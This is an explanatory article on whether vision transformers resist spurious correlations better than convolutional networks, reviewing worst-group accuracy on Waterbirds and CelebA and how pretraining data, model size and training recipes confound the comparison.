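# Vision transformers and convolutional networks on spurious-correlation benchmarks

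## The benchmarks, the score and the two kinds of network

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a label and a property of the data that holds in most training examples, even though the property does not define the label. Image classifiers pick up such links easily. Most photographs of gulls and ducks contain water, so a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds can classify most of its training images correctly by responding to the water, but it will then misclassify a gull standing in a wood. The water is a spurious feature, while the webbed feet and the shape of the bill are core features because they define the label.

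For most of the 2010s, the standard image classifier was the convolutional network, which builds up its description of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Since 2020 it has competed with the vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and can combine information from any patch with any other. In March 2022, the preprint *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* reported that vision transformers resist spurious features better than convolutional networks. Ghosal and Li (2023) later published the work as a journal article under the same title. The claim rests on a few benchmark datasets and mostly on one score, and both have quirks that affect how the results should be interpreted.

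### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The central benchmark in this literature is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built to test their own training method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which includes a pixel-by-pixel outline of each bird, and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. Seabirds such as albatrosses and pelicans, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, are labelled "waterbird", and every other species is labelled "landbird". The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Because the researchers assigned the backgrounds themselves, they know exactly how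 strong the link between bird type and background is.

A group is all the images that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. Ghosal and Li list the training counts. The last column shows how a classifier would do if it used only the background.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
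|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which break the usual link between label and background. Together they contain 240 images.

The background-only classifier answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water and "landbird" whenever it detects land. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on the remaining 240. Its average accuracy is high even though it has no information about birds. Worst-group accuracy (WGA), the lowest test accuracy in any group, exposes this problem. For the background-only classifier it is 0. A coin toss would get about 50% in every group, so a WGA below 50% means that the classifier does worse than chance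 on at least one kind of image.

Ordinary training gives a network little reason to avoid this. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard procedure, looks for the network weights θ that make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

(1/n) × Σ loss(θ; image, label)

That sum ignores groups. The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the images in it, so misclassifying them raises it very little. A large network can still classify them correctly, because it has enough capacity to fit every training image. Sagawa and colleagues trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with ERM until it classified all the training images correctly, including those 56. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% but its WGA was 60.0%. It had fitted the waterbirds on land in the training set without learning a rule that held for new ones. Only the WGA on test images is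 therefore informative, and all WGA figures below are test figures.

The average accuracy reported beside a WGA also needs care, because the test set does not have the training set's lopsided proportions. Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over the two backgrounds in the test set, since the rare groups would otherwise hold too few images to measure. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, lists 642 test images of waterbirds on land, so one image moves the accuracy on that group by 0.16 points. On this test set the background-only classifier would get a plain average of 50%, compared with 95.0% in training.

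To repair this, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set:

average accuracy = Σ over groups of (training share × test accuracy)

With these weights, the background-only classifier again scores 95.0%. The weighted average estimates how a classifier would do on new images mixed in the same proportions as the training images. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compute it the same way in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. However, changes in the minority groups barely affect it. If a network improved from 60% to 90% on waterbirds on land and changed nowhere else, its weighted average would rise by about a third of a point. A plain average over the test images would rise by more than three points, so average accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the papers weight them the same way. WGA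 does not have this problem because it uses no weights.

The validation set, on which researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, is balanced like the test set. Sagawa and colleagues point out that this makes tuning easier than it would be in practice, where a validation set split from the available data would be as skewed as the rest. Tuning a network for WGA on these images uses group information, even if the training is plain ERM. Researchers also use these images for last-layer retraining, which refits only the final layer of a trained network.

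### CelebA, in two versions, and ColorMNIST

The second common benchmark, CelebA, is a large collection of real photographs of celebrities, with yes-or-no attributes for each image. In the standard task, which Sagawa and colleagues set up, the label is whether the person is blond and the spurious feature is gender. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) gives the group sizes for the 162,770 training images: 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Women make up 94% of the blond images, and blond men make up less than 1% of the training set.

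The link between gender and blond hair differs in kind from the one in Waterbirds. Only 24% of the women in the training set are blond, so a classifier that used gender alone could do no better than to answer "not blond" for everyone, which is right 85% of the time. Being male, however, is strong evidence against blond hair, since only 2% of the men are blond. A network that uses this evidence will tend to misclassify blond men whose hair color is ambiguous. The test set has 180 blond men, so each photograph changes accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues report a WGA of 47.8% for tuned ERM, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

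The name CelebA also refers to a different task. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) studies whether a classifier trained to predict grey hair can flag images that belong to none of its classes. In its training data, 82.9% of the grey-haired people are men and 82.9% of the others are women. Ghosal and Li reuse the grey-hair task to compare transformers and convolutional networks. They count 4,010 grey-haired images, of which 3,208, or 80%, show men. They also report that about 80% of the men are grey-haired and about 80% of the women are not. If so, the training set has only about 8,000 images, a twentieth of the standard one.

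The minority groups are much easier to classify in the grey-hair task than in the blond-hair task. One in five grey-haired images goes against the usual link, compared with about one in seventeen blond images, and the published scores reflect this difference. Ghosal and Li fine-tuned a 50-layer convolutional network with the same general pretraining data as the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues. On Waterbirds, where both teams used the same images, the two networks have almost the same WGA, at 63.5% and 63.7%. On "CelebA", Ghosal and Li's network scores 83.1% with grey hair, while the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues scores 47.8% with blond hair. The networks can hardly explain this 35-point gap, since they perform alike on Waterbirds. Scores from the two versions cannot be ranked together, and both versions remain in use (grey hair in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*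 (2024), blond hair in most work on WGA), so a reader has to check which attribute a paper predicts before comparing scores.

Ghosal and Li also use a third test, ColorMNIST, which shows handwritten zeros and ones on coloured backgrounds. Each digit appears on two of the four colours in 90% of its training images and on the other two in the remaining 10%. They score models by recolouring the test images and counting how often the prediction stays the same, so there is no WGA for this test.

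### How a convolution and a self-attention layer process an image

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over this grid. A filter three pixels wide and three high has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. At each position, the layer multiplies the 27 numbers under the filter by these weights and adds up the products to get one output number. It uses the same weights at every position. A layer has many filters, so its output is a grid with many numbers at each position, which the next layer takes as input.

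A convolution is local, meaning that each output number depends only on the few pixels under the filter. After one such layer a position carries information from a 3 × 3 square, after two layers from a 5 × 5 square, and after ten from a 21 × 21 square. Real networks also shrink the grid along the way, so this square grows faster. The network can combine information from a bird's bill and its feet, a hundred pixels apart, only after several layers. The background can still affect the prediction, because a typical convolutional network ends by averaging its grid over all positions, including those that show forest, into a single list of numbers. A linear layer then turns that list into a score for each class.

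The vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, instead starts by cutting the image into square patches of, for instance, 16 × 16 pixels. An image of 384 × 384 pixels, the size at which Ghosal and Li fine-tune on Waterbirds, yields 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the medium-sized model. The network adds a learned vector for the patch's position to this vector, because it would otherwise have no record of where the patch came from. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token belongs to no patch, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image.

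In a self-attention layer, every one of these vectors produces three new ones by multiplication with learned weights: a query, a key and a value. To update patch i, the layer compares its query with the key of every patch j by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides the result by the square root of the vectors' length, and passes the 577 scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The new vector for patch i is the average of all the values under these weights. In matrix form:

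A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

Here the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The layer performs this operation in several parallel units, called heads, and combines the results. A small network then processes each patch separately.

In an example with three patches, one on the bird's bill, one on its foot and one on the forest, the bill's query might give a scaled score of 2 with its own key, 1 with the foot's and 0 with the forest's. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the bill's new vector comes mostly from the bill, with some from the foot and a little from the forest. The calculation doesn't use the distance between patches, so self-attention can be global from the first layer on, but whether it is depends on the learned weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the heads of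 a trained model attend, and found that some heads in the lowest layers covered most of it while others attended mainly to nearby patches.

If training had instead produced a high score between the bill and the forest, the forest would dominate the bill's new vector, and information about the background would spread through the network in a single step. Self-attention can gather the parts of a bird and leave out the rest, but any preference for birds over forests has to come from the data.

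### The model families

ResNet is the standard convolutional network for comparison. Each of its blocks adds its result to its own input, so the block only has to learn a correction, which makes it practical to train networks of 50 or 100 layers. BiT (Big Transfer) is a ResNet with different normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that these changes help when a pretrained network moves to a new task. BiT model names give depth and width, so BiT-R50x3 has 50 layers that are three times as wide as usual. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is also purely convolutional, but it borrows many choices from transformers, including larger filters and a modern training recipe.

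Among the transformers, ViT is the plain vision transformer described above. In "ViT-B/16", B stands for the Base size and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. DeiT has the same architecture but was trained on a smaller dataset, with heavy data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and a second network as a teacher. Its successor, DeiT-III, keeps the architecture nearly unchanged and revises the training recipe again. Swin uses self-attention only inside small windows of neighbouring patches, and shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders. Because its attention is local, Swin is useful for separating the effect of self-attention from the effect of attending across the whole image.

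| Family | How it mixes information across the image | Parameters in millions |
|---|---|---|
| BiT | Convolution | 23.5 (R50x1), 42.5 (R101x1), 211 (R50x3) |
| ConvNeXt | Convolution | 27.9 (Tiny), 49.5 (Small), 87.5 (Base) |
| ViT | Global self-attention | 5.6 (Tiny), 21.8 (Small), 86.1 (Base) |
| DeiT-III | Global self-attention | 21.8 (Small), 38.3 (Medium), 85.8 (Base) |
| Swin | Self-attention in local windows | 27.5 (Tiny), 48.8 (Small), 86.7 (Base) |

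The sizes are the ones Ghosal and Li list for the models they tested. ConvNeXt and Swin match almost exactly at each size, and Ghosal and Li report that they also need the same amount of computation per image. A ViT and a DeiT-III of equal size differ almost only in their training.

### Pretraining, and what a comparison can confound

Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, too few for a large network to learn useful visual features from scratch. Researchers therefore pretrain the network on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on the smaller dataset. Before fine-tuning, they replace the last layer, which has one output for each class in the general dataset, with a new layer that has one output for each class in the new task (two for Waterbirds). Full fine-tuning updates all the network's weights.

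The general dataset is usually one of two versions of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that ImageNet-1k has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and that ImageNet-21k, which contains it, has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. Some papers call the larger set ImageNet-22k. Ghosal and Li report 12.8 million images for the larger set, but by either count it is about ten times the size of ImageNet-1k.

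How much a network gains from the larger set depends on its architecture. Convolutional layers have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, while a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their large transformers did worse than BiT networks on ordinary image classification after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, but overtook them with more pretraining data. They also pretrained a small ViT and a ResNet-50 that needed similar compute on subsets of an internal Google dataset. The ViT was much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. These are average accuracies and do not measure reliance on spurious features, but they show that a comparison at a single pretraining size can favour either architecture, depending on the size.

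Published models differ in training schedule, optimiser and optimiser settings as well as in data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues caution that these training choices can affect their own comparisons of efficiency between architectures. For example, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k uses self-attention, while a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k uses convolution. But the ViT also has more than three times as many parameters, was pretrained on ten times as many images, and quite possibly used different augmentation, learning rate and image resolution. If it classifies more of the waterbirds on land correctly, we can't tell from this comparison whether the cause is its architecture or its data and training.

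## The 2022 result: ViT against ResNet with the same pretraining images

Soumya Suvra Ghosal, Yifei Ming and Yixuan Li removed one of these confounds in their March 2022 preprint, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* They compared three ViT models with three BiT networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and fine-tuned each one with plain ERM on Waterbirds and on the grey-hair version of CelebA, with three runs per setting. They argue that the comparison isolates the effect of the architecture because the pretraining images are the same.

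### Worst-group accuracy

The table gives their test accuracies in percent, as the mean of the three runs. The number after ± is the standard deviation.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, WGA | Grey-hair CelebA, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 | 96.8 | 89.3 ± 2.0 | 94.1 ± 0.5 |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.8 | 96.3 | 85.5 ± 1.2 | 91.5 ± 1.6 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 5.6 | 89.5 | 71.7 ± 0.2 | 88.6 ± 3.9 |
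| BiT R50x3 | 211 | 94.9 | 80.5 ± 1.0 | 89.8 ± 0.4 |
| BiT R101x1 | 42.5 | 94.1 | 77.5 ± 0.5 | 89.3 ± 0.8 |
| BiT R50x1 | 23.5 | 92.1 | 75.1 ± 0.6 | 87.7 ± 1.6 |

Both families improve on Waterbirds as they grow, so the fairest comparison is between models of similar size, and the table has only one such pair. ViT-S/16 and BiT R50x1 differ by less than two million parameters, and the transformer leads by 10.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.8 on CelebA. ViT-B/16 has about twice as many parameters as R101x1 and fewer than half as many as R50x3. It beats them by 11.8 and 8.8 points on Waterbirds, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain the BiT networks' lower scores. However, parameter count is a crude measure, since Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to train your ViT?* that it reflects neither a network's speed nor its capacity.

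The Waterbirds gaps are large compared with the spread between runs. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, the 8.8-point gap between ViT-B/16 and R50x3 corresponds to about 56 of the group's 642 test images, and ViT-B/16's standard deviation to about 13 images. On CelebA, the lead of ViT-S/16 over R50x1 is less certain, because both scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. These standard deviations reflect only the randomness of fine-tuning, since the three runs in each row of the table start from the same pretrained network. They don't measure how much the score would change if someone repeated the pretraining.

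The average accuracies are probably plain averages over the test images, so they are not comparable with the weighted averages of Sagawa and colleagues. With weights taken from the training set, R50x1 could average 92.1% only if it misclassified at least 7% of the easy images, those in which bird and background agree.

ViT-Ti/16, the smallest transformer, has a lower WGA on Waterbirds than any of the BiT networks. It is also the only one of the six models that did not classify every training image correctly. Its training accuracy was 95.7% on average and 81.6% in the worst group. Ghosal, Ming and Li attribute this to its small capacity. The smallest BiT has four times as many parameters, so the comparison can't show how a convolutional network of the same size would do. But self-attention and ImageNet-21k pretraining together are not enough for a high WGA. On CelebA, ViT-Ti/16 has a WGA of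 88.6%, between two BiT scores, with a standard deviation of almost four points. A second table in the preprint's supplement gives 84.6% for the same model, which is below every BiT.

### The same bird on two backgrounds

WGA compares different birds on different backgrounds. To see whether the background alone changes a prediction, the three authors pasted the same cut-out bird onto both a water scene and a land scene. They repeated this to get 11,788 pairs of images. Their consistency measure is the share of correctly classified birds that keep the same prediction when the background changes:

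consistency = Σ I[f(x) = y and f(x̄) = f(x)] / Σ I[f(x) = y]

Here x is the bird on one background, x̄ is the same bird on the other, y is the true label and f is the network's prediction. I[…] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over all pairs. This formula is from the journal version of Ghosal and Li's paper. The preprint's formula divides by the total number of pairs instead, but its text describes the same ratio as the journal version, and the score for ViT-B/16 is the same in both.

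If a network classifies 90 of 100 birds correctly on the first background and 81 of those 90 correctly on the second, its consistency is 81/90 = 90%. A background-only classifier would score 0, because it changes its answer whenever the background changes. A classifier that always answers "landbird" would score 100%, so high consistency is informative only together with high accuracy.

| Model | Consistency | WGA on Waterbirds |
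|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 93.9 | 89.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 93.3 | 85.5 |
| BiT R50x3 | 92.9 | 80.5 |
| BiT R101x1 | 92.2 | 77.5 |
| BiT R50x1 | 88.9 | 75.1 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 77.6 | 71.7 |

Both measures rank the models in the same order, but the gaps differ greatly. ViT-B/16 leads the best BiT by almost nine points in WGA but by only one point in consistency. The background affects the large BiT's predictions almost as little as the best transformer's when measured by consistency.

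Part of the difference comes from how the measures count birds. Consistency is an average over all pairs, and about three quarters of the birds in Waterbirds are landbirds. If the two networks differed only on waterbirds, a difference of 8.8 points there would change consistency by about two points. The pairs also seem to include birds from the training set, since 11,788 is the number of photographs in all of CUB, and 4,795 of those were used for training. Both networks had already learned to classify these birds correctly on one background, which probably helps them on the other and narrows the gap further. The two results are compatible if the advantage of ViT-B/16 lies mainly in a small class of difficult images. They give less support to the idea that transformers in general rely less on backgrounds.

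In a similar test on ColorMNIST, Ghosal, Ming and Li trained models on white digits. They randomly recoloured 2,100 test images, using ten background colours and black or white digits, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. ViT-B/16 kept its prediction for 100% of the pairs. The models' consistency dropped most with black digits on a white background. This combination changes the colour of the digit as well as the background, so the drop may not come from the spurious feature.

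### Removing the counterexamples

Five of the six networks fit all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, yet their worst-group accuracy on the test set differs by up to 14 points. Ghosal, Ming and Li suspected that ViT models generalise better from these few counterexamples. To test this, they fine-tuned ViT-S/16 and BiT R50x1 on training sets with progressively fewer waterbirds on land, down to only five.

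Both networks got worse as the counterexamples were removed, but ViT-S/16 declined more slowly and stayed ahead. With 90% of the waterbirds on land gone, R50x1 performed close to random. Those images make up only about 1% of the training set, so much of R50x1's 75.1% WGA depended on about fifty photographs. The authors plotted these results but gave no table of values, so the exact lead at each step is hard to state. They conclude that ViT is more robust because it generalises better from minority images, but that it still relies on spurious features when such images are scarce.

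The experiment supports the second conclusion better than the first. If ViT-S/16 learns more from each counterexample, it should stay ahead of R50x1 as counterexamples become rarer. But it should also stay ahead if pretraining had already given it features that separate birds from backgrounds more cleanly, because fine-tuning would then have less to correct. The curves fit both explanations. Removing every counterexample would help to tell them apart, since a network cannot generalise from images it never sees. Even the most extreme setting kept five waterbirds on land and all 184 landbirds on water. The landbirds are counterexamples too, because they penalise a network for treating water as proof of a waterbird.

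### Images with only the spurious feature

The last test uses images that contain the spurious feature but not the core feature, a set-up that Ghosal, Ming and Li took from earlier work by Ming, Yin and Li. The Waterbirds test images are landscapes without a bird. The CelebA images show bald men, who have the spurious feature (male) but no hair colour to classify. The ColorMNIST images are the digits 5 to 9 on red or green backgrounds. A network that relies on core features should respond weakly to all of these, while one that relies on the background will classify a lake with no bird as a waterbird with high confidence.

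To measure the response, the authors use the energy score, which they compute from the network's outputs s₁ and s₂ for the two classes:

energy = −log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Outputs of 6 and −2 give an energy of about −6, and outputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give about −1. A low energy means the network gives a large output for at least one class. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen bird image from the test set gets a lower energy than a randomly chosen landscape. Chance is 50%.

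| Model | AUROC, Waterbirds | AUROC, CelebA | AUROC, ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 88.4 | 98.8 |
| ViT-S/16 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 97.7 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| BiT R50x3 | 59.0 | 85.3 | 84.1 |
| BiT R101x1 | 59.5 | 85.6 | 81.4 |
| BiT R50x1 | 63.4 | 85.7 | 88.4 |

On Waterbirds, the AUROC gap between ViT-B/16 and R50x3 is 32 points, much larger than the gap in WGA. With the threshold set so that each network accepts 95% of the real bird images, R50x3 also accepts 96.0% of the empty landscapes, which is no better than chance, while ViT-B/16 still accepts 56.8%. On CelebA, the AUROC gap shrinks to about three points.

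These scores do not follow WGA closely. ViT-Ti/16 has the lowest WGA on Waterbirds but a higher AUROC there than any BiT. Within the BiT family, R50x1 has the lowest WGA and the highest AUROC. The energy score depends on the magnitude of a network's outputs, which the learning rate and length of fine-tuning can change without changing any predictions. Both settings differed between the two families, so some of the 32 points may reflect the networks' general confidence and have little to do with backgrounds.

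### Fixed and free factors in the comparison

Ghosal, Ming and Li used the same pretraining images for both models, so ViT's advantage can't be explained by its having seen more data. But Ghosal, Ming and Li also found that transformers did worse than BiT on Waterbirds after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, so the result depends on which images the models share. Several other factors varied along with the architecture.

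One difference is the pretraining recipe. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) reports training the ImageNet-21k version of BiT for 90 passes over 14.2 million images, with stochastic gradient descent, a basic optimiser, and no augmentation beyond random crops and mirror images. The ViT models in the preprint come from timm, a public library of pretrained networks that includes those of Steiner and colleagues. That team used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, tried 28 combinations of augmentation and regularisation, and trained for either 30 or 300 passes over ImageNet-21k. The length of training affects ordinary accuracy. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, their best ViT-S/16 reached 76.0% with the short schedule and 80.5% with the long one, from the same pretraining images. These figures do not show whether WGA rises in the same way.

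The comparison therefore does not control for pretraining compute, and the published figures do not show whether the networks use similar compute per image. The preprint gives only parameter counts. In the journal version, Ghosal and Li list 0.4 million operations per image for BiT R50x1 and 4.6 billion for a transformer with almost as many parameters. The BiT figure cannot be right, because the network uses each of its 23.5 million weights at least once per image.

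The fine-tuning recipes also differed, with each family given settings close to those its own developers recommend. BiT followed Kolesnikov and colleagues' fixed rule for small datasets, which is 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.003. The ViT models used a learning rate of 0.03, with 1,000 steps for the two smaller models and 2,000 for ViT-B/16. At 512 images per step, BiT went through the Waterbirds training set about 53 times and ViT-B/16 about 214 times. The length of fine-tuning can affect WGA even after average accuracy has levelled off. Ghosal, Ming and Li found that ViT-S/16's average test accuracy levelled off after 30 passes, but its accuracy on minority images kept rising until about 50. They did not publish the same curve for BiT.

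Finally, the preprint does not compare ViT with a modern convolutional network, since BiT dates from 2019. Izmailov and colleagues tested ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and further trained on ImageNet-1k, and it reached a WGA of 88.9% on Waterbirds, within half a point of ViT-B/16. They saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks in their experiments. However, their ConvNeXt is larger than ViT-B/16 and had the extra training on ImageNet-1k, so the comparison is not matched. ConvNeXt Base, which does match ViT-B/16 in size, reached only 76.7% when Ghosal and Li fine-tuned it for the journal version.

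## How the gap changes with the pretraining data

The 76.7% score for ConvNeXt Base comes from a larger experiment in the journal version of *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, in which Ghosal and Li varied both the architecture and the pretraining images. They tested three sizes each of two transformer families, DeiT-III and Swin, and two convolutional families, BiT and ConvNeXt. Each model had one version pretrained on ImageNet-1k and another on ImageNet-21k. After fine-tuning on Waterbirds, all 24 networks classified every training image correctly.

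### Four families, two pretraining sets

The table shows the largest model of each family. The scores are WGA on the Waterbirds test set, in percent.

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Base | Transformer | 86.7 | 61.7 | 87.5 | 25.8 |
| DeiT-III Base | Transformer | 85.8 | 69.6 | 82.5 | 12.9 |
| ConvNeXt Base | Convolutional | 87.5 | 66.1 | 76.7 | 10.6 |
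| BiT R50x3 | Convolutional | 211 | 60.3 | 80.5 | 20.2 |

The larger pretraining set raises worst-group accuracy (WGA) for every model, including the eight smaller ones not shown in the table. The gains range from 6.4 points for ConvNeXt Tiny to 27.8 for Swin Tiny. Average accuracy changes much less. For Swin Base, it rises from 92.3% to 95.7% while WGA rises by almost 26 points, so most of the benefit is on the group of bird images that the network classifies least accurately.

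The order of the models also changes. Swin Base moves from third with ImageNet-1k pretraining to first with ImageNet-21k, while ConvNeXt Base drops from second to last. The choice of pretraining set therefore changes which architecture appears to resist spurious features better among these four networks.

### Splitting the difference between Swin and ConvNeXt

Swin Base and ConvNeXt Base are the best pair for separating the effects of architecture and pretraining data because they match in size and computation.

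| | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Effect of the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Base | 66.1 | 76.7 | +10.6 |
| Swin Base | 61.7 | 87.5 | +25.8 |
| Swin's lead | −4.4 | +10.8 | |

Switching from ConvNeXt to Swin lowers WGA by 4.4 points when both are pretrained on the small set but raises it by 10.8 points when both are pretrained on the large one. Pretraining on the large set instead of the small one raises WGA by 10.6 points for ConvNeXt and 25.8 points for Swin. Swin pretrained on the large set reaches 87.5%, which is 21.4 points above ConvNeXt pretrained on the small set.

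If the two effects simply added up, the order would not matter. Swin with the large set would score 66.1 − 4.4 + 10.6 = 72.3%. Its actual score is 15.2 points higher:

87.5 = 66.1 − 4.4 (architecture alone) + 10.6 (data alone) + 15.2 (both together)

The last term is an interaction, which appears only when both the architecture and the data change, so it can't be attributed to either alone. Splitting it equally, which is only a convention, would attribute 3.2 points to the architecture and 18.2 to the data. The 3.2-point average would also obscure that the architecture's effect changes sign.

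Neither architecture nor pretraining data alone explains the gap between Swin and ConvNeXt. Swin falls behind ConvNeXt when both are pretrained on ImageNet-1k, so self-attention does not make a network robust by itself. ConvNeXt gains less than half as much as Swin from ImageNet-21k, so the data is not the only factor. The results support the narrower claim that Swin benefits more than ConvNeXt from the larger dataset. Measuring errors instead of accuracy, or ratios instead of differences, would change the size of the interaction, but Swin would still be behind with ImageNet-1k and ahead with ImageNet-21k.

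Ghosal and Li give no standard deviations for these networks, and a lead of 4.4 points is not large compared with the deviations of up to two points that they report for ViT and BiT. The reversal does appear at all three sizes, though. Their notes on fine-tuning list settings for the transformers and BiT but not for ConvNeXt, so its low scores may partly reflect settings that did not suit it. The much higher score of the larger ConvNeXt that Izmailov and colleagues tested is consistent with this explanation.

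The 10.6 and 25.8 points measure the combined effect of several changes in pretraining. Besides more images, ImageNet-21k has many more classes, so a network has to learn much finer distinctions. Each family's developers also chose their own training schedules for each dataset.

### Other pairs of similar size

The gap changes a lot with the pretraining data for Swin and ConvNeXt, and little or not at all for the other transformer family. The table lists the transformer's lead in WGA over a convolutional network with a similar number of parameters. Negative numbers mean the transformer is behind.

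| Transformer and convolutional network | Lead with ImageNet-1k | Lead with ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| Swin Base, ConvNeXt Base | −4.4 | +10.8 |
| Swin Small, ConvNeXt Small | −5.1 | +9.0 |
| Swin Tiny, ConvNeXt Tiny | −12.5 | +8.9 |
| DeiT-III Base, ConvNeXt Base | +3.5 | +5.8 |
| DeiT-III Medium, BiT R101x1 | +4.9 | +3.3 |
| DeiT-III Small, BiT R50x1 | +1.6 | +1.1 |

DeiT-III leads its convolutional counterpart by one to six points with either pretraining set, and the larger set hardly changes the lead. Against BiT, the lead shrinks slightly. BiT R50x3, a purely convolutional network, gains 20.2 points from ImageNet-21k, more than any DeiT-III model does. So Swin benefits more from extra pretraining data than convolutional networks do, but this does not hold for transformers in general.

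The large interaction also appears in Swin, which uses local attention, but not in DeiT-III, which uses global attention. This suggests that global attention is not the reason robustness improves steeply with more pretraining data.

WGA rises with model size in all four families after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but with ImageNet-1k the largest model is not the best in any family. There, ConvNeXt Small beats ConvNeXt Base by 1.5 points and BiT R101x1 beats the five times larger R50x3 by 4.6, while the differences within Swin and DeiT-III are below one point. Ghosal and Li connect this to earlier theoretical work on convolutional networks, which found that enlarging a network that already fits all its training data can raise its error on minority groups. In their view, a large pretraining set counteracts this effect.

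Two further transformer families, tested only with ImageNet-1k pretraining, did no better. The Robust Vision Transformer (RVT), modified to withstand image corruption and adversarial attacks, reached a WGA between 48.2% and 67.8%. The Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT), which shrinks the grid of patches from stage to stage as a convolutional network does, reached between 34.5% and 57.5%. Across all the transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k, WGA ranges from 34.5% to 69.8%, while the six convolutional networks lie between 60.3% and 67.6%. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, the choice of a particular transformer matters more than the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network.

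### The same comparison on CelebA

The journal version reports results for DeiT-III and BiT, but not Swin or ConvNeXt, on the grey-hair version of CelebA. The scores are again WGA in percent.

| Model | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III Base | 87.2 | 93.7 | 6.5 |
| BiT R50x3 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 1.5 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 86.7 | 90.9 | 4.2 |
| BiT R101x1 | 84.9 | 89.8 | 4.9 |
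| DeiT-III Small | 85.8 | 88.7 | 2.9 |
| BiT R50x1 | 83.1 | 87.7 | 4.6 |

In the two pairs of models matched in size, BiT gains slightly more than DeiT-III from a larger pretraining set. Ghosal and Li conclude that transformers benefit more, citing the two largest models, where the transformer gains 6.5 points and BiT 1.5, but those models differ in size more than twofold.

The convolutional scores are also less certain than they look. In the preprint, Ghosal, Ming and Li reported a WGA of 90.9% for BiT R50x1 and 90.2% for R101x1, both pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The journal version has 83.1% and 84.9% for them, with the same average accuracies, and Ghosal and Li do not comment on the change. With the older figures, ImageNet-21k would lower the WGA of R50x1 by 3.2 points instead of raising it by 4.6. The CelebA results are therefore weak evidence on whether the two kinds of network respond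 differently to more data.

### Training from scratch, and fine-tuning on fewer images

The difference between the families disappears without pretraining. Ghosal and Li trained three ViT and three BiT models on Waterbirds from random starting weights. All six fitted the training set perfectly but had a WGA near zero on the test set, with reported values between 0.01 and 0.1.

Those values cannot be ordinary percentages if waterbirds on land are the worst group. One correct image out of 642 is 0.16%, so even an average over three runs could not be 0.01%. The values may be fractions, which would put WGA between 1% and 10%. Either way, the networks do much worse than random guessing in at least one group.

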